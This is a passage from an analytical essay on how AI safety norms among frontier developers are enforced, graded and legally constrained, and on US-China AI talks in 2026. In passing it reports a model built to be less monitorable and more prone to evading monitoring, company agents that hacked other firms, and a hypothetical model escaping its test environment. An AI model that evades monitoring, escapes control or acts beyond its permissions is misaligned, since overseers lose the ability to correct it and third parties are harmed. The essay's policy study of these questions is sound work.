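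| Rival companies | Published documents and the finished product | Criticise, or drop the practice too |

Staff know the most about whether a company keeps its commitments. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said that OpenAI had starved the team of resources and broken its public commitment on computing power, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI*, a post from that month. OpenAI lost two senior researchers, one of them a co-founder. But the team's work ended after they left, NBC DFW reports, so the resignations also removed the people with the most reason to insist that OpenAI keep its pledge.

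A researcher who leaves a company is not necessarily punishing it for breaking a norm. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause two weeks later, so his resignation cannot have been a response to that decision.

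Customers see little of a company's safeguards and mostly react to news. At about the time it dropped its promise, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the Claude app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. Consumers apparently rewarded the public stand, and the change to Anthropic's safety policy, which many of them had probably never heard of, did not prevent the surge. Downloads are a poor measure of revenue, though, and a hospital or bank that had built its software around Claude could not have switched that quickly.

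Investors could press for caution, but they have little reason to object to a breach that makes money. OpenAI has restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, nobody had ever held a Delaware company of this kind liable for neglecting its mission, and the plan left enforcement largely to shareholders instead of public agencies. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks before a planned public share sale. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety. Even if the original report was right, it doesn't show that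 investors asked for the change. But a company that expected investors to punish such a change would have had good reason to make it at another time.

Journalists can turn an internal decision into a public problem, though they usually need an insider to reveal it. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that worried security experts. In a letter on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had released a model that it acknowledged would be less monitorable and more prone to evading monitoring, only weeks after the company's agents had hacked other firms. (A model is monitorable if people can follow its reasoning well enough to catch misbehaviour.) The article may have prompted some of the letter's questions. A senator's letter can embarrass a company, but it doesn't oblige it to change the model.

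### Grades for broken promises

Outside graders try to make companies' scattered promises comparable. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

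| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
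| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some cited what competitors were doing. Reviewers wrote that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the index urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse them.

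Yet Anthropic kept both its C+ and its first place, and Meta's grade rose. The overall score averages six domains, so a company that loses a full letter grade in one domain loses about 0.17 points overall, roughly half the distance between one grade and the next. Good work in other domains can offset a broken promise. An index that measures safety in general probably should work this way, but averaging makes the overall grade a weak deterrent against breaking any particular promise.

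The institute admits that it can't verify what companies report and often can't tell a secretive company from a careless one. One reviewer objected that the domain on current harms, which relies heavily on benchmarks, is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

A company could also object that the graders are not neutral. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A careful company might reasonably reject that proposal. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode advocates AI regulation. It also includes academics such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote two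 of the race models discussed earlier. But there is little sign that the institute's disagreements with companies decided the ranking. Its founder, Max Tegmark, told Axios that Anthropic was perhaps the "most striking" example of a company giving in to competitive incentives, but the panel still ranked Anthropic first.

Grading works better when a company has promised something specific. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, they asked whether a company did it internally, whether it used outside testers, and whether the tests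 covered the listed risks. A company scored a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

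A zero here means that a company had published no evidence of keeping a promise, not that it had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it. Some signatories also build few models. The score is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of how often companies break their promises. Wang and colleagues also cannot tell which practices the commitments caused, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

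The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They may have scored highest because companies that work together hold each other to a standard, but it may be enough that they have large safety teams, more public attention and the kind of models the commitments were written for. Later counts, such as METR's count of published safety frameworks, measure different promises, so they can't show whether compliance with these commitments has improved.

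### Governments and rivals can punish restraint too

Governments have the strongest penalties, but they have used them for their own purposes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve OpenAI's restructuring, and they obtained 20 concessions in return. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the agreements, the most important concession is that OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The officials had this leverage because OpenAI needed their approval, whereas a company can usually drop a voluntary practice quietly without anyone's permission.

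The Defense Department, by contrast, penalized Anthropic for keeping a limit. When Anthropic refused the two military uses, the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which is a harsher penalty than any grade in the index.

Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. It said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. Whatever the terms, the deal meant Anthropic stood to lose more by refusing, because the government had another supplier. Under a working norm, rivals would have declined the work or at least waited. Rivals can also enforce a practice by criticising whoever drops it, as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to go further and punish a company together.

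### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff can enforce a norm only if they know what their employer will let them do. On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

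OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not publicly specify the policies or the information involved.

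The researchers replied in an open letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked to The Information about Astra or had any outside contact beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

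Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays Wang's explanation, which was that OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. Her explanation did not involve METR. She said that OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting and that she had later asked the IT department to remove that access. She also said that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

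On 22 October the *Journal* added that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher (summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*, 2026). The chats were on Signal, which OpenAI considered an unapproved app, though it said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but an employee who uses them cannot later prove that a conversation was harmless.

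The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI may have had clear written policies on sensitive information that the researchers broke, and their managers may also have let them work more freely with outsiders during an emergency. According to the letter, internal policies "were being developed in real time" after the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak believed that close contact with evaluators was within OpenAI's policies and norms. If all of this is true, the researchers relied on permission that their managers had given only through their behavior, and OpenAI could withdraw it after the researchers had acted on it. Companies like unwritten norms partly because they can deny them, but employees have an interest in written rules because only the employer can decide afterwards what an unwritten rule was.

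OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said his conversations with outsiders had been within the company's norms. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's account, but noted that OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

The 2026 dismissals may have hurt OpenAI most by making other employees more cautious, though this is hard to measure. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work as they used to. If so, OpenAI has weakened the group best placed to notice its next breach. The researchers had also warned that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but this did not happen. OpenAI told reporters the next day that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say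 they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). In November it named METR among them, under the kind of written protocols that Korbak apparently lacked.

### When a breach changes what others expect

Punishing a breach can help preserve a norm. After the criticism of Grok 4, xAI published the missing system card, and other companies could go on expecting a card with each major model. A breach does more damage when it leads other companies to stop expecting the practice, which can happen whether or not the company responsible is punished.

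In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent confident that its rival will. Suppose its confidence starts at 95 percent and falls by ten points each time the rival lapses. The developer still holds back after the first lapse, at 85 percent, but stops after the second, at 75 percent, even though the second lapse was no worse. A public penalty can prevent this by convincing onlookers that the lapse won't happen again. Bad publicity may therefore protect a norm even if it barely hurts the company that broke it.

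The promises to pause seem to have failed in this way. Several developers added exceptions that applied if rivals were careless, and Anthropic dropped its promise altogether in February 2026. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". By summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, the leading developers endorsed a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and none offered to go first. Each company may have reached this position separately as its models came closer to the thresholds. But the reason Anthropic gave was what it expected its rivals to do, and few rivals would now be surprised if a company broke a promise to pause on its own. The companies' conduct has held up better than their promises, since OpenAI and Anthropic both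 paused some work later that year without requiring anyone else to.

Companies may next stop keeping their models monitorable. A July 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others recommended reading a model's intermediate reasoning to detect risks, and warned that this ability could be fragile. After the dismissals, OpenAI agreed that preserving it required a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. But if Astra's design makes it more capable and OpenAI loses little by using it, competitors will have to decide whether they can keep their own models easier to monitor without falling behind.

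Between 2024 and 2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military applications and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Government contracts would have tempted each company even if the others had kept their bans, so the bans may never have been a norm. But the reversals changed what the government could expect from developers. Once all the major ones were willing to do military work, the Defense Department could treat Anthropic's two remaining limits as a reason to replace it.

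## Antitrust law and the line between parallel conduct and agreement

In the United States, rival companies could break the law by promising one another to keep a safety practice, even though that is the obvious way to stop any of them from abandoning it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to hold back products is a standard example. Competitors who each decide independently to hold back products don't violate Section 1, so companies have a legal reason to leave safety norms unspoken.

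### When parallel conduct becomes an agreement

Under Section 1 the agreement itself is the offence, and prosecutors need not show that anyone carried it out, according to a Justice Department manual quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Without an agreement, identical behaviour is lawful under this section even if customers suffer. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone did not prove a conspiracy among film distributors that had all refused to supply a suburban Baltimore cinema with new releases. Each distributor had its own commercial reasons for refusing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Court found the complaint inadequate because it described only conduct that each company might have chosen independently.

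Conspirators rarely sign a contract, so courts also accept indirect evidence, which lawyers call "plus factors". Typical examples are a motive to act together, conduct that would be against a company's interest unless its rivals did the same, and communications that suggest a deal. The first two prove little in an industry with few sellers, because such companies watch each other closely and may follow a rival's price rise without any contact. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected a case against four mobile carriers that had raised their text-message prices and had met through a trade association, because they could have followed one another's price rises without an agreement.

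Courts can find a conspiracy with little direct evidence. In a 1939 case, the manager of a Texas cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices. No one proved that the distributors had discussed it with each other. But most of the demands took effect, and any distributor acting alone would have risked losing business. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had joined a conspiracy by going along with a plan that they knew depended on all of them.

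If an AI company makes a sacrifice only because it expects its rivals to do the same, that is good evidence of a tacit norm, but a plaintiff could also offer it as evidence of a conspiracy.

### Europe requires less contact

European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate to reduce the risks of competing without having reached an agreement. A company may adapt to what it sees its rivals doing, but the law prohibits contact between them that reveals what either side will do next. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between Dutch mobile operators, about the commissions they paid to dealers, could be enough for a concerted practice. If a company stays in the market after such a meeting, the Court presumes that it uses what it learned there, unless the company proves otherwise.

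Parallel conduct alone doesn't prove a violation in Europe either. In 1993 the European Court of Justice threw out most of a case against wood pulp producers that had announced their prices every quarter, because the structure of the market could explain the matching prices. But European regulators remain wary of companies that signal their pricing plans in public. In 2016 fourteen container shipping lines promised the European Commission to stop publishing non-binding plans to raise prices.

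### A pause at four levels of coordination

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a response when tests reveal a dangerous capability in a model. The developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models. The first developer investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

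Suppose that Alder, one of the invented developers from earlier sections, finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Birch is training a similar model. They could coordinate a pause in several ways:

| What Alder and Birch do | Risk under US law | Risk under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone whether to pause | Low | Low |
| Each announces the conditions on which it would pause | Low for one statement, higher if rivals answer it | Low to moderate |
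| They privately exchange test results | Moderate | High if the results reveal release plans |
| They sign a pausing agreement | High | High |

The American ratings for separate decisions and for a signed agreement follow Felstead's (2026) Lawfare analysis, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The other ratings are inferences from the case law.

If Alder publishes its finding and stops, and Birch reads the report and stops too, neither has agreed to anything. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers publish short test reports before each release, so that outside researchers can object and press the developers to pause. But Alaga and Schuett would prefer any other version of their proposal, because in this one nobody checks whether developers comply, and a single holdout could cause the disaster. Felstead points to a 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause large training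 runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

Alder could instead announce in advance that it will pause if its competitors do. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks already make conditional statements of this kind. An essay by the Anthropic Institute, quoted by Felstead, also says that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A company can make such a statement without agreeing to anything, but the statement sounds like an offer. American regulators can use a separate law on unfair competition to act against an offer even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal terms for ending a price war.

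Private exchanges of test results are harder to classify. American courts usually judge information sharing by the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* expects most joint testing and incident reporting to survive that review, but warns against sharing release dates or prices. Test results can themselves reveal release dates, however. In this example, if Alder tells Birch that its model has failed a biological weapons safety test, Birch also learns that Alder's next product will probably be late. Alaga and Schuett advise developers who report a dangerous capability not to mention plans to pause, but a competitor can easily guess those plans.

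A signed agreement would work best but carry the greatest legal risk. In Alaga and Schuett's version, developers commission outside tests, notify each other of failures, pause until the models meet the threshold, and pay a penalty if they break the contract. A court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, which is normally illegal per se, whatever the reasons for it. Judges sometimes apply the rule of reason instead when an arrangement is unfamiliar, but even that might not help. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is too dangerous. EU law has an exception for agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but a pause doesn't fit it well.

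Alaga and Schuett find a mutual auditor more promising. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same testing organisation, which tells all of them to pause if any model fails. They suggest that the go-between could reduce the antitrust problem, but note that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead agrees that this version is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's product. The auditor's independence would help most if its tests left little room for discretion, because the developers could then show that they were not choosing when to stop.

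### A lawsuit built from public statements

A lawsuit has already challenged public statements about slowing down. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California.

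Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs say that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay, which said that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, as the offer. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

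Lehane's statement is the most useful evidence for the plaintiffs, because it confirms direct contact between competitors. But working together on safety is not the same as agreeing to delay products, and the public statements summarised in the article don't settle which models the companies would slow, by how much or for how long. American law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, which covers at least part of what the executives said. The plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and they don't need to, because good motives don't excuse an illegal agreement. Their allegations are untested, but the suit shows that companies can face antitrust claims even when they do their signalling in public.

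### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum gives rivals a more controlled way to talk. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to attack or misuse the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary and goes through the Forum, which is a nonprofit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* found very few public details about how the exchange works, so outsiders cannot judge how much it has achieved.

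These categories are fairly similar to what security companies tell each other about computer viruses. A warning about a new attack helps every recipient protect its product without limiting what it can sell. Information about capabilities is more sensitive because it may also reveal how far a competitor has progressed.

Alaga and Schuett would go further and require Forum members to promise to pause. They think separate agreements with the Forum would avoid the antitrust problem of a direct contract between developers. That seems too hopeful, because American courts can treat an association's rules as an agreement among its members. The engineers who lost in 1978 were also following the rules of their own association.

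### Lawful norms are harder to sustain

According to Felstead, a pause works best if developers commit to it, notify and check on each other, and face consequences for cheating. The central difficulty is that each of these features would also help a court establish that an agreement existed and what its terms were. To reduce the legal risk, Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make their commitments independently, avoid discussing their plans, and not retaliate against those that refuse to take part. But each developer then has to guess what the others mean to do.

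Antitrust law lets each company decide for itself to punish a breach by racing again, as in the repeated game, because this is the kind of competition the law is meant to protect. Employees, customers and outside graders can also penalise a company without creating an agreement among competitors. The law mostly discourages a clear common rule and a reliable way of checking that everyone follows it.

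The payoffs used earlier give a rough idea of the cost. Mutual restraint is worth 3 per period, mutual racing 1 and racing alone 5, and d is the weight a company gives to the next period. An unspoken norm needs a d of at least 0.84 if a breach takes four periods to detect. Suppose that a written agreement with inspections reduces the delay to one period, but brings an expected legal cost of L in each period of restraint. Restraint is then worth 3 − L, and it holds if

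d ≥ (2 + L) / 4.

If L is 0.8, companies can sustain the agreement with a d of only 0.7. Two companies with a d of 0.75 could not sustain the unspoken norm, so signing would raise what each gets per period from 1 to 2.2. If their d were 0.9, they could keep the norm without a contract, and signing would add the legal cost with no benefit. Once L exceeds about 1.36, the agreement is harder to sustain than the norm. Antitrust risk therefore matters least to very patient companies, and it does the most damage when companies need an agreement to trust each other but the legal cost deters them from signing.

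### Exaggerated risk or cover for collusion

Some lawyers think antitrust law gives AI companies more freedom to cooperate than the companies assume. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) also expects most forms of cooperation to survive a challenge, and notes that regulators have limited resources and must choose their cases. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without waiting for new legislation, though Felstead suggests they may have tested only public models because they feared regulators.

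This reply is convincing for shared tests and warnings about threats, but much less so for a joint pause. A company that would eventually win in court could still face years of litigation and claims for triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal regulators decide not to. But a company that doesn't want to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether its legal concerns are sincere.

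The opposite worry is that safety talks could shelter collusion. A joint slowdown lets the leading companies earn money from their existing models for longer and spend less on replacing them, whether or not they are sincere about the danger. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

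Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, or that a lagging one might do so to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and whistleblower protections. A pause would be easier to trust if an outsider decided when it began and ended, and if it covered only models with the dangerous capability. An open-ended promise to "go slower" has neither safeguard, and a cartel could use it just as easily.

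### Proposed remedies in late 2026

New guidance from regulators seems the least controversial remedy. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. They had already withdrawn healthcare policies that protected some information sharing, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and they later extended the public comment deadline to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). They were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

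Restoring the old text would do little for frontier developers. It presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. A pause works best when every leading developer joins, but that would leave no such substitutes.

Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of a panel of antitrust experts, several of whom favoured such letters or other guidance. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought regulators should not weigh lost competition against safety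 at all, but preferred guidance to a statute because guidance is easier to withdraw if it turns out badly.

The narrowest proposals for Congress would protect only information sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange warnings about computer attacks, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff put forward a bipartisan bill in July 2026 to protect AI laboratories that share information about threats. Neither the draft nor the bill is designed to cover a joint pause.

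To allow pauses, Felstead proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act already requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual harm rather than triple that amount. It doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so Congress would have to add an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses with a specific safety trigger. AI companies have asked for something broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

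Guidelines and review letters don't stop private plaintiffs from suing, but a statute could. Consumers brought the September case over the slowdown, and they could have done so even if the Justice Department had approved every conversation between the companies.

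## Unwritten restraint between the United States and China

Antitrust law does not bind governments, so the United States and China could promise each other almost anything about AI. By early December 2026 they had put only a few sentences in writing, one about nuclear weapons and the others about setting up talks and a channel for emergencies. Any restraint between them is mostly unspoken.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

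American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). That November, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

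The talks resumed after Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

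Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, opened that dialogue in New York in September, during a round of trade negotiations. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as calling it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, which is consistent with the earlier talks in Geneva. Under this arrangement, the officials who negotiate tariffs also handle AI, which makes it easier to trade a safety measure for a commercial favour. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised against such trades.

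A near miss may have added urgency to the New York talks. On 18 September, two days before they began, CNN reported that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst rejected the report and the military called off plans to board the ship. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, suggests the incident led to the emergency channel. Neither government has linked the two, and the Pentagon did not comment, so the timing is only suggestive.

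Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September their governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

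The next exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Five days later, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November and mentioned no session. The Chinese commerce ministry did announce a meeting of the new Board of Trade that month, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials may have met about AI without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced a session. The dialogue had produced no joint text by the end of the month.

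### Two versions of each agreement

The two governments have issued separate accounts each time, and the accounts differ.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol on best practices, to keep models from nonstate actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange *by* November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange *in* November, and a channel for AI incidents |
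| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human being involved | AI should always remain under human control |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts, which are almost identical except in what they call AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text, however, says "AI" throughout. The difference is probably cosmetic, though a literal reader could take an "SI incident" to mean only an accident with the most powerful systems.

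A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. The cargo ship case involved a chatbot's mistake inside one country's armed forces, and a military is unlikely to report such an error to the country whose ship it nearly boarded. A model that escapes from a company's test environment would be an easier case, but only if the company tells its government promptly. If criminals attack a hospital with a Chinese model that anyone can download, it isn't clear which government should warn the other.

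Chinese negotiators seem to know this. They told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, that they had run short of time in September and left the specifics for November. The account's commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

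The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ on military AI. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi saying that AI should stay under human control but mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but until Beijing confirms it, Washington can't accuse China of breaking the agreement.

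### Whether the nuclear statement restrained anyone

In November 2024, the United States and China both affirmed that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each already thought the policy wise, and neither made its own depend on the other's.

The Biden administration committed the United States to human control of nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, two years before Xi said anything similar. The United States would therefore probably have kept the policy even if China had refused to join the statement, whereas under a tacit norm one would expect each country's restraint to depend on the other's.

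Both countries also give up little through this restraint, since few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Still, a government that fears a first strike might want a system that retaliates even if its leaders are dead, and the Soviet Union built a partly automated one. China has fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more reason to worry about losing them in a surprise attack. But there is no sign that China was about to automate its forces and gave up the plan in return for an American promise.

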